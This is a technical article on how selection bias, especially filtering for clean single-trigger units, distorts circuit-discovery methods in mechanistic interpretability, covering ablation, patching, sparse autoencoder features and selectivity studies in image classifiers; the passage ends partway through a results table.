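# Selection bias in methods for finding interpretable circuits in neural networks

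## What a circuit is and how selection can bias the search for one

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour of the whole network. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Training produces the algorithms inside a language model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Researchers then have the numbers and the outputs, but no account of how the numbers produce the outputs.

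A network has too many parts to study one by one, so every search for a circuit picks some parts and leaves out others. Many searches pick the parts that are easiest to interpret, which respond strongly to one recognisable thing, such as a single word, and to little else. Selection bias is the error that can result when researchers generalise from those parts to the whole network.

### Neurons, attention heads and features

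Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

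Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes weights over the earlier tokens (it "attends" to those with large weights) and copies information from them. Blocks called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, come between the attention steps. They work on one position at a time and consist of neurons. A neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its learned weights, adds up the result and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The output is a single number, the neuron's activation, which *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) treats as its "activation level". A neuron activates, or fires, on a token when this number is large there. A head outputs a vector rather than a single number, so researchers usually describe it by where it attends and what it writes.

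The size of the search depends heavily on the choice of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a fairly small model from Google. The same model has only 234 units if each attention head and each whole MLP block counts as one.

Sparse autoencoders supply a third kind of unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small research model. Each SAE rewrites an activation vector x as

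x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where the v's are fixed directions, the f's are coefficients that change from token to token, b is a constant and ε is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The SAE has 64 times as many directions as x has entries, and training penalises large coefficients, so on any one token nearly all of them are zero. Each direction is a feature, and it activates when its coefficient is above zero. The error term is not small change: in these SAEs it held 1 to 15% of the variance in x. Any of these units, or a connection between two of them, can serve as a component of a circuit.

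### A circuit for finishing a sentence

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues with "Mary". A model could get this answer by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. To measure how well GPT-2 small picks the right name, Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

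Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before, some use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and some, the name mover heads, copy the remaining name into the output. Formally, the model is a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another, and a circuit is a subgraph. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They concede that, under this definition, what counts as a circuit depends on the method that finds it.

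One way to show that a head takes part in a circuit is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with something uninformative and measures the effect on the output. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant, which zeroing removes along with the information. They instead used the head's average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. A third option, resampling, uses the component's activation from a run on a different input. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of search methods. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zeroing and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons.

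Activation patching is the more controlled version, and it takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on the Mary and John sentence and stores every activation. The second run uses a corrupted sentence in which no name repeats, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The third run uses the original sentence, but replaces one head's activation with its activation from the corrupted run and recomputes everything downstream. If Mary's lead over John falls sharply, that head carried something needed for the answer. Patching from the original run into the corrupted one tests whether the head is enough to restore the answer.

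The obvious test of a candidate circuit is faithfulness, which researchers measure by ablating everything outside the circuit and seeing how much of the behaviour remains. The 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's margin, falling short by 0.46.

Faithfulness alone can mislead, as a toy case from Wang and colleagues shows. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and answers correctly if either one works. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness but miss half the mechanism. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, so that removing the circuit removes the behaviour. In the toy case, the model still answers correctly after the researcher ablates the circuit, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. Marks and colleagues check both properties by scoring the circuit and the rest of the network on a scale where 0 is the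 performance with every component ablated and 1 is the full model's performance. A good circuit should score near 1, and the rest of the network near 0.

Wang and colleagues set a harder standard. Knock out any subset K of the circuit, once in the circuit alone and once in the full model, and the two should still perform alike:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K in C

where F is the average margin, C the circuit and M the model. There are too many subsets to try them all. Random subsets, and whole classes of heads, gave small gaps. A greedy search for the worst subset found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire margin. So the most famous circuit in the field is faithful, and by its discoverers' own test it is incomplete.

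### Why researchers wanted clean units

The labels on those heads ("name mover" and so on) make the circuit an explanation rather than a list of 26 coordinates. A unit needs to do one describable thing to be labeled this way, and units in neural networks often don't. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several kinds of input with no obvious connection. If a neuron fires on legal citations and also on recipes, the reader learns very little from its presence in a circuit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that attention heads have the same problem.

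The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether the text is in French, and an SAE's features are estimates of these. Superposition works because most features are absent most of the time. A single number can hold two features if the network stores one as a positive value and the other as a negative value, and the two rarely occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that a decoder with a simple nonlinearity can recover two such features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. When a network represents thousands of features in a few thousand dimensions, an individual neuron helps represent many of them.

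Polysemanticity differs from superposition in that, as Shi and colleagues note, neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition if the features occupy separate directions that don't line up with the neurons. In either case, the practical advice was to look for better directions than those of individual neurons. SAEs are meant to find such directions, and early results were encouraging. Marks and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, who rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. With SAEs, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, whereas explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons.

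That comparison is somewhat biased toward the SAEs because some of the nodes were error terms, each containing everything the SAE missed at that point. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and removing the error terms from the residual stream badly damaged performance. Later work has also narrowed the gap. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 result by Arora and colleagues, who built agreement circuits from plain neurons. These circuits were about as sparse and faithful as those built from SAE features. Researchers now disagree about whether most neurons were clean all along.

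### Search by response and search by causal effect

One way to look for a circuit is to start with what individual components respond to. The researcher runs the model over a large body of text, lists the passages on which each component fires most strongly, and looks for a common theme. The researcher then keeps only the components with a clear theme and traces their connections to earlier and later components.

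In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an automated filter to find SAE features that respond to a single token. A feature passed if one token accounted for most of its strongest responses, that token was well ahead of the runner-up, and it was a complete word. In GPT-2 small, 364 of the 294,912 features across the twelve layers passed, or about one in 800. (The paper reports 1.48% because it divides by the number of features in a single layer.) Cho and colleagues then tested what those features do, although a filter of this kind can be used without such a test.

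A readable theme is weak evidence on its own. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people see the concepts they already have, that annotators given different text collections have found quite different meanings in the same direction, and that people can often find a plausible interpretation even for arbitrary directions. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call a method "causal" only if it intervenes on the network or its input, so they class SAEs themselves as correlational.

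The other way starts from interventions. The researcher chooses a task, a set of prompts with corrupted counterparts, and a measure of performance, then tests which components change the output when altered. Most of these tests use one of three procedures.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts with the whole graph and works back from the output. At each component, it replaces the value of each incoming connection, one at a time, with the value from the corrupted prompt. If this moves the model's predictions further from the original by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the connection. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of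 which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tries. Edge attribution patching avoids this with an approximation:

estimated effect of patching ≈ (change in the activation) × (gradient of the performance measure)

The gradient measures how fast the output would change under a tiny change to a connection, and one backward pass computes it for every connection at once. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the change, which it often doesn't. Marks and colleagues, who apply the same approximation to SAE features, found that it underestimates effects in the earliest layers.

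A third method is to learn a mask. Each component gets a mask value between 0 (off, its corrupted activation) and 1 (on, its normal activation). Gradient descent adjusts all the values together to preserve the model's output, with a penalty for each component left on. The values are then rounded to 0 or 1, and the components that remain on form the circuit.

All three procedures select components only by what happens when someone changes them, not by what they respond to. They therefore don't select for purity, and a neuron with nine unrelated triggers gets into the circuit as easily as a neuron with one. Marks and colleagues picked their features by estimated effect and only afterwards asked people how readable the features were. This order matters because the ratings could have come out badly.

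Selection for purity can still enter in other ways, most of all through the choice of task. Conmy and colleagues observe that researchers usually choose a clearly defined behaviour because its circuit will be easier to interpret, and Wang and colleagues say they chose theirs partly because an interpretable algorithm for it exists. Sharkey and colleagues call this habit "streetlight interpretability" and think it gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that researchers fix the boundaries of a task in advance, even though the model may use several mechanisms within them.

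The choice of units can do it too. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs alone and studied only heads, yet with all the MLPs after the first knocked out, GPT-2 small could not do the task. Then there is publication. Papers seldom show the loop of guesses and failed tests behind a label, Sharkey and colleagues note, only the description that survived. And an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, which argues that many MLP neurons are already interpretable, makes its case with selected groups of neurons, according to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*

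### Selection bias

In statistics, selection bias is the difference between a property as measured in a selected sample and the same property in the population, when the chance of getting into the sample depends on that property or on something correlated with it. For an average, the size of the bias has an exact form:

sample average − population average = Cov(property, selection) / share selected

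where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If selection has nothing to do with the property, the covariance is zero and the sample is a fair guide.

If 100 of 1,000 neurons are clean, a researcher who keeps only those 100 and then describes the sample will report that 100% of the neurons are clean, when the true share is 10%. The bias is the covariance between being selected and being clean (0.09) divided by the share selected (0.1), or 90 percentage points. Worse, the reported figure would be 100% whether three or 900 of the neurons were clean, so it carries no information about the true share. If a less accurate filter keeps 90 of the clean neurons and 45 of the others, the sample is 67% clean, but that figure still mostly reflects the filter rather than the network.

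The filter itself is fine, and the claim "these 100 neurons are clean" is true. The error is using that claim to draw conclusions about the other 900 neurons or the network as a whole.

The bias also affects properties that nobody selected for. Of the 364 features that passed the filter of Cho and colleagues, 91% are in the first of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, though that layer holds only a twelfth of all the features. Studying only those 364 would give a misleading picture of where the model does its computation.

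Search by causal effect has a different selection problem. Components chosen for their large effect on certain prompts tend to look stronger on those prompts than on new ones, because some of them had a large effect by chance. The remedy is to test the components on new prompts and compare them with random components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, does both. In one setting, its chosen heads on their own fell 0.28 short of the intact model's margin of 0.55, while a random set of about the same size fell 0.65 short.

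This literature conflates three questions that need separate evidence: whether a component is readable, whether it matters causally, and how much the circuit leaves unexplained. Judging readability requires examining the component's responses, including the weak ones. Testing whether it matters causally requires an intervention because, as Shi and colleagues put it, a feature "described well in words need not be used by the network". Determining how much is unexplained requires measuring everything outside the circuit. A purity filter guarantees that the selected components are readable but doesn't answer the other two questions.

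A circuit can be made of causally important components and be easy to interpret, yet account for only a small part of the model's performance. Marks and colleagues found a small circuit for verb agreement across a relative clause, where the model must match a verb to "athlete" in "The athlete that the managers like". They selected the components by estimated causal effect and could read the circuit as a sensible algorithm, in which some features detect the number of the subject and others carry this information past the end of the clause. To keep the labelling manageable, they set a high threshold, which left 86 nodes. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, so the labelled nodes did not account for about four fifths of the model's performance on the task.

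## Choosing components by how cleanly they respond

The search that found the verb-agreement circuit estimated causal effects before assessing readability. A purity-based search reverses this order. Its five steps are collecting examples, scoring them, applying a threshold, naming and tracing, and each step excludes something.

### From top examples to a circuit

The first step lists each component's strongest responses. Cho and colleagues used the top 20, the number available on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features and their labels. One of their features responds to forms of the word "follow" and is active on about 0.02% of tokens, so it would fire about 400 times in two million tokens. A list of 20 leaves out the weakest 95% or so of those responses. Components that fire too rarely to fill a list drop out entirely.

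Cho and colleagues then score each list in two ways:

gap ratio = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

lexical purity = (slots taken by the most common word) / 20

Here v₁ and v₂ are the highest and second-highest activations on the list. If they are 10 and 6, the gap ratio is 0.4. If one word takes 15 of the 20 slots, the lexical purity is 0.75. Differences in capitalization, leading spaces and inflection don't matter, so "Follow" and "followed" count as the same word.

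The scores reduce the list to two activations and one count. They discard the surrounding text and the identity of the less common words. A feature with ten slots filled by "Paris" and ten by other capitals gets the same purity as one with ten filled by "Paris" and ten by unrelated words, although the first looks like a detector for cities.

Nor do the scores always measure what they appear to. The "follow" feature has a purity of 1.00, so every slot holds some form of "follow". By the printed formula, its gap ratio of 0.40 is therefore the drop from one occurrence of the word to the next, and not a lead over a competing word. Another feature, for "Parks", has a purity of 0.64 even though "parking" and "Recreation" are among its top words. (A count out of 20 can't give 0.64, so the published scores must come from a slightly different calculation.)

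The third step is the threshold. Cho and colleagues kept features with a gap ratio of at least 0.3, a lexical purity of at least 0.6 and a complete word as the top token. In GPT-2 small, 4,227 features met the first two conditions, but only 364 met all three. The last condition requires a token that starts a new word, which has nothing to do with purity, yet it removed more than nine tenths of the features that had passed the other two.

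Cho and colleagues call these settings conservative, partly because random data produce a gap ratio above 0.77 only 1% of the time. For the gap ratio, this reasoning seems backwards. The threshold is only 0.3, so random data must pass it more than 1% of the time, and possibly much more. The settings are strict because they require all three conditions together.

Next, a person or (more often) a language model reads the top examples and writes a description. One automatic label on Neuronpedia associates a unit that fires on "fact" with factual statements or fact-checking. But the unit's top examples also include "fact" followed by "ories", as in "factories", and the software package "factoextra", so the unit may well respond to the four letters rather than to the idea of a fact. Someone who reads only the label won't know about the examples that don't fit it. Of the 364 features that passed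 the filter, 36% have an automatic description that doesn't contain the feature's own top token.

The last step is tracing connections between components. If the filter applies at both ends of a connection, every connection to an impure component is removed. This leaves very little to trace in GPT-2 small, because nearly all the features that passed are in the first layer and only five are in the last six layers. A circuit made of these features alone would have almost nothing between reading a word and predicting the next one. The researcher has to either stop there or bring back the rejected components.

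### What the top examples hide

Researchers have known since at least 2021 that a component's strongest examples can be misleading about what it encodes. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that individual neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, appeared to encode a single simple concept but in fact encoded something far more complex. A neuron's strongest examples shared a theme within one dataset but shared an unrelated theme in another. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion.

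They traced it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the text. A common corpus contains only a narrow slice of the sentences that English allows, and the top 20 are only the most extreme cases in that slice. In a corpus of sports reports, for example, the top sentences will be about sports even if the neuron responds to something much broader. They advised testing any interpretation on several datasets.

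A strong trigger can also crowd out weaker ones within a single dataset. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on "Paris" and 6 on thirty other cities. If "Paris" occurs at least 20 times in the text, it fills every slot and the lexical purity is 1.0, even though the neuron responds to 31 words.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) gives some reason to disregard weaker responses. It examines concept vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that are supposed to stand for a concept such as joy, and compares activations on tokens that express the concept with activations on tokens that don't. Even at the best layer, only around 40% of the activations on tokens with the concept exceeded the level that 98% of activations on the other tokens stayed below. The rest were hard to tell apart from noise. The strongest activations are therefore the right place to look to name a direction.

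But the same figure means that most instances of the concept fall outside the range that a list of top examples covers. Weak activations can affect the output even when people can't interpret them, because later layers still receive them.

A list of top examples also can't show which inputs fail to activate a component. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 examples that activate an SAE feature and asked it to write ten similar texts. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it. In a million-feature SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the features they tested scored at least 0.9 on an automated measure of interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

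Tian and colleagues tested whether the language model had simply written poor imitations. They gave human judges 62 of the texts that had failed to activate their intended feature, mixed with genuine examples, without saying which were which. The judges rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones. So the features were missing inputs that belonged with those that activated them. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over inputs that a more general one would be expected to cover.

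About 6% of interpretable features is not a large share, but it may be an underestimate. Tian and colleagues tested only features with enough examples that still activated when shortened. This requirement excluded 79% of the features in this SAE, and they say it may favour simpler features.

Their measure also compares a feature only with its own examples. A feature that fires on every mention of watermelon and on no other fruit has perfect sensitivity, but it misses nearly all the cases that matter to someone studying how the model handles fruit.

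### When the filter keeps the weaker neuron

Choosing components by how cleanly they respond can put the wrong one into a circuit. In an invented example, a class of inputs has 10 tokens. Neuron P fires on one of them and nothing else. Neuron Q fires on 8 of the 10 and on 4 tokens outside the class. Precision is the share of the tokens a neuron fires on that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's tokens that the neuron fires on.

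| | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lexical purity | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Logits lost on each class token it covers, after ablation | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Average loss over all 10 class tokens | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Q's purity is low because its 12 tokens share the 20 slots. If they share them evenly, no token gets more than 2, so Q's purity is 2/20, or 0.10. A threshold of 0.6 keeps P and rejects Q, even though Q matters more to the class. Ablating P lowers the class's logits by 2.0 on one token, an average of 0.2 across the class's ten tokens. Ablating Q lowers them by 0.5 on each of eight tokens, an average of 0.4.

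A lower threshold would not help much. The lowest possible purity on a list of 20 is 0.05, when every slot holds a different word, so a threshold low enough to include Q would include almost every component. Counting slots by class rather than by word would work better. Tokens from the class would fill 12 to 16 of Q's slots, depending on which tokens appear twice, giving a purity of 0.6 to 0.8. But the researcher would have to specify the class beforehand, which lexical purity does not require.

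The result also depends on how the tokens are weighted in the average. The table treats all ten as equally common. If P's token made up more than about a fifth of the class's occurrences in real text, and the other nine were equally common, P would have the larger average effect. P is also the better place to look if the question is about that one token, but it can't stand in for the mechanism that handles the class. Clean features also have effects in real models. Cho and colleagues found that deleting single-token features lowered the logit for their token in 178 of 208 layer tests.

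### How the cutoff shapes the conclusion

The choice of threshold can change a study's finding as well as which components it selects. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, asked whether language models use separate neurons for separate kinds of thinking, as the human brain does. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they ranked the MLP neurons by estimated causal effect and kept the top 0.1%. They measured the overlap between each pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one.

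The ranking here is by causal effect and not by purity, but the researcher still has to decide where to cut it. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis at four cutoffs:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

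The difference is statistically significant and in the same direction in every row, but its size depends on the cutoff. The first row suggests largely separate systems for each kind of thinking, while the last suggests a mild preference.

Han and colleagues say the decline occurs because the strongest neurons are the most specialised, and wider cutoffs add weaker neurons that many tasks share. They add that some of the decline is mathematical, because larger sets drawn from the same pool overlap more by chance. This effect seems small, since two random sets of 5% would overlap by about 2.6%, and subtracting that from both figures in the last row raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5.

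Neurons below the strictest cutoff also matter. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model did a different task in the same domain. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points when they replaced the top 0.05% and by 43 points when they replaced the top 5%, though the larger replacement also lowered accuracy on tasks in other domains by about 17 points. A 0.05% cutoff therefore selects the most specialised neurons but misses much of the effect.

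The choice of detector can matter even more. In the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues found almost no single-token features when they looked at top activations. They attribute this to a conversion step that changed how those activations are distributed. They then compared each feature's direction with the vectors that represent individual tokens in the model, without using activations. This method found 2,872 single-token features in the same SAEs, and each fired on its supposed token at least once in the test text.

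The second detector keeps features whose gap ratio, now computed from similarities between directions, is above the 99th percentile for their layer, so it can never select more than about 1% of a layer. Cho and colleagues applied it to eight SAEs of the same size, trained in different ways on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and found that single-token features made up between 0.92% and 0.99% of the features in six of them. They conclude that the prevalence of such features is insensitive to the SAE's activation function. But the cutoff would produce a figure slightly under 1% for almost any SAE, so the agreement is mostly a result of the cutoff.

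### Why researchers filter for purity anyway

Despite these problems, researchers use purity filters mostly because mistakes about clean components are much easier to detect. If a feature supposedly responds to "triangle", anyone can test this by running the model on text with and without triangles. A claim that a feature represents "formality" is much more open to argument. Cho and colleagues chose single-token features because the right answer is known, so researchers can compare two SAEs on the same token without first debating whether two features mean the same thing.

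A clean component's name can also predict what it does. Cho and colleagues checked whether the output token that each feature's direction most favours is the same token the feature responds to. It was for 89% of single-token features and 12% of the other features. The filter used only activations, so this is a fairly independent check that the names refer to something in the model and not just to a pattern in the examples.

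Someone who wants to edit how a model treats one word needs a direction for that word. Changing neuron Q would also affect the four tokens outside the class, and possibly other things nobody had listed.

Wilam (2026) makes a related case in *Calibrated concept profiles* for reading a model's own neurons without an SAE. This avoids relying on a second trained model, and researchers can remove the named neurons to test what they do and repeat the reading at another stage of training. But Wilam thinks most such readings fail as measurements, because the thresholds have no unit and nobody states which population of inputs the examples come from.

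The proposed remedy is to generate the inputs from a declared list of properties. To find neurons for the Python "for" loop, Wilam generates one set of prompts with real loops and another in which "for" appears elsewhere, such as in a comment or a string. The score is the neuron's average activation on the first set minus its average on the second, divided by how much its activation normally varies at that kind of position in code. A score of 2 means the neuron's average activation is higher on real loops than on the other prompts by twice that normal variation. Repeating the test with newly generated prompts shows how much of the score is noise.

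A neuron that responds to both loops and something else can still score highly for loops, although strong responses to other things will widen its ordinary spread and lower the score somewhat. Wilam still needs a cutoff to decide which neurons carry a construct, and uses the top 5%. Some neurons will always fall in the top 5%, so the method also compares the results with shuffled labels and with an untrained copy of the network.

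### Splitting an impure component instead of discarding it

A component with several triggers may represent several interpretable features, in which case rejecting it discards useful information. Two recent tools try to separate the triggers.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of language-model agents to describe what activates a neuron. One agent reads the passages that most activate the neuron and writes a deliberately broad description. Another breaks the description into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol # in a comment". The system groups similar conditions, takes one description from each group and rewrites it up to five times. After each rewrite, a separate model uses only the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

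The neurons studied had around five clusters each in Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. The final average correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, and even the highest leaves more than half of the variation in activation unexplained.

A single label can miss some of what a neuron responds to. An existing method described one Llama neuron as responding to certain American cities, mostly ones with a university, such as Corvallis and Auburn. NeuronScope gave the same neuron three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and the names of populated places anywhere. Each category contains the one before it. The neuron may be a general place detector that responds most strongly to a few places. That is quite different from a neuron that responds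 to both legal citations and recipes, but a purity filter would treat both as impure.

The number of clusters is less reliable than it looks because NeuronScope clusters sentences written by a language model, not the activations themselves. Two ways of phrasing one trigger can therefore count as two triggers. Another Llama neuron received six descriptions, five of them explicitly about programming and two about the symbol #. NeuronScope also starts with the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, so it too overlooks weak responses, and it adds a further selection bias by covering only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer.

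Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, work with ResNet-50, an image classifier, and measure how clearly a unit's responses split. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a unit, convert them to vectors with CLIP (a model that represents images and text in the same space) and divide them into two to five clusters. Their index multiplies three scores:

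PSI = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂

S measures how well separated the clusters are, Q measures how closely they match the dataset's labels, and D measures how much better each cluster fits its best text description than its second best. The hats mean each score is calibrated against a null, a version of the data that should contain no real structure. Chance would give a calibrated score of 0.5 and the maximum is 1, so a unit needs high values on all three to score highly overall.

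Using a null is a good idea that most purity filters lack, but one of the nulls here doesn't work as described. For S, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the vectors at random. Rotation preserves every distance between points, so the rotated vectors have the same clusters as the originals. It is hard to see how that comparison could perfectly separate real units from chance, as they report. The ranking of units is also unstable. When they used 40 patches instead of 50, the new ranking's correlation with the original was about 0.42. They acknowledge that choosing the top patches can miss triggers that produce only moderate activation.

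Gupta and Kumar also ran an intervention on ten high-scoring units. Replacing a unit's strongest patch with another from the same cluster raised the unit's activation by 0.15 on average, while using a patch from its other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real, though one might expect a unit with two triggers to respond to both. The experiment changes the image and measures the unit's own activation, so it doesn't test whether the classifier uses the unit.

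## Testing whether clean components are the ones that matter

To test whether purity reliably indicates which components a network uses, a researcher has to intervene on both the components a purity filter would keep and those it would discard.

The full test scores every component on its purity and on its causal effect, such as the accuracy the network loses when the researcher ablates it. The researcher ranks the components by each score and compares the rankings, usually with Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

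A single correlation can hide what happens at the top of the purity ranking, which is the only part a filter uses. Suppose a filter keeps 50 of a network's 1,000 components, and 10 of those 50 are among the 100 components with the largest effects. That is twice the five expected from a random selection, but the filter has still discarded 90 of those 100 components.

The comparison needs random components as controls, and they should match the clean ones in number and activity, because removing many components does more damage than removing a few, and removing one that is nearly always off changes very little. The controls should also come from the same layers as the clean components if purity varies with depth, as it does in GPT-2 small. The answer depends on what the researcher measures at the output, and an early dispute about image classifiers was mainly about this choice.

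### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran something close to the full test on three networks. One read handwritten digits, one sorted small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and one sorted larger photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They scored each unit for class selectivity:

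selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. Selectivity resembles lexical purity, with classes in place of words, but it uses every test image, so it doesn't miss what a list of top examples leaves out.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero, one at a time, and measured how much worse the network did on the test images. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was close to zero, at 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, zeroing highly selective units did no more damage than zeroing the others.

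Some of that negative correlation could come from depth. Units in later layers were more selective, and removing them did less harm, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found most of the negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones. They concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading, but cautioned that they had measured selectivity only for classes and that the result might differ for simpler features.

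*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the ablations but recorded accuracy on each class separately. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%.

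Both results can be right because overall accuracy is the average over the classes. If accuracy on one class out of 365 falls by 23 points, the average falls by 0.06 points. Even a fall from 100% to zero on that class would lower the average by only 0.27 points. Removing a selective unit mostly harms a few classes, so overall accuracy barely changes.

Zhou and colleagues also found that removing less selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy more. But a unit's selectivity predicted how much removing it affected the class that changed most. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit reduced some class's accuracy by over 10%.

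The largest of 365 noisy drops will be well above zero even for a useless unit. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, which gave them directions that mixed the original units, and ablated those directions. The real units had larger maximum drops than the random directions. In a second experiment, they removed units one after another, starting with those whose removal most damaged accuracy on a given class. Removing the first five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units made a negligible difference.

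A selective unit's preferred class is only a fair guide to which class will be hurt most by removing the unit. Given a unit's selectivity for every class, a simple classifier correctly predicted the most affected class in 38% of cases. Chance would be well under 1%, so the selectivity scores clearly carry information, but the prediction was still wrong for most units.

A circuit is supposed to carry out one behaviour, so the measure used by Zhou and colleagues is usually more relevant to finding circuits. For example, a clean bed detector belongs in an account of how the network recognises bedrooms. The measure used by Morcos and colleagues becomes relevant when the researcher also claims that the whole network works through such detectors.

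### Training networks to be less selective

Single-unit ablation has a limit that both papers share. It shows what happens when someone removes a unit from a network that was trained with the unit in place, and it can show no effect when other units carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, wanted to know whether networks need selective units in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

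loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

| Network | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | +2 points |
| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | none detectable |
| ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | none |
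| ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 | about 20 times | −2 points |
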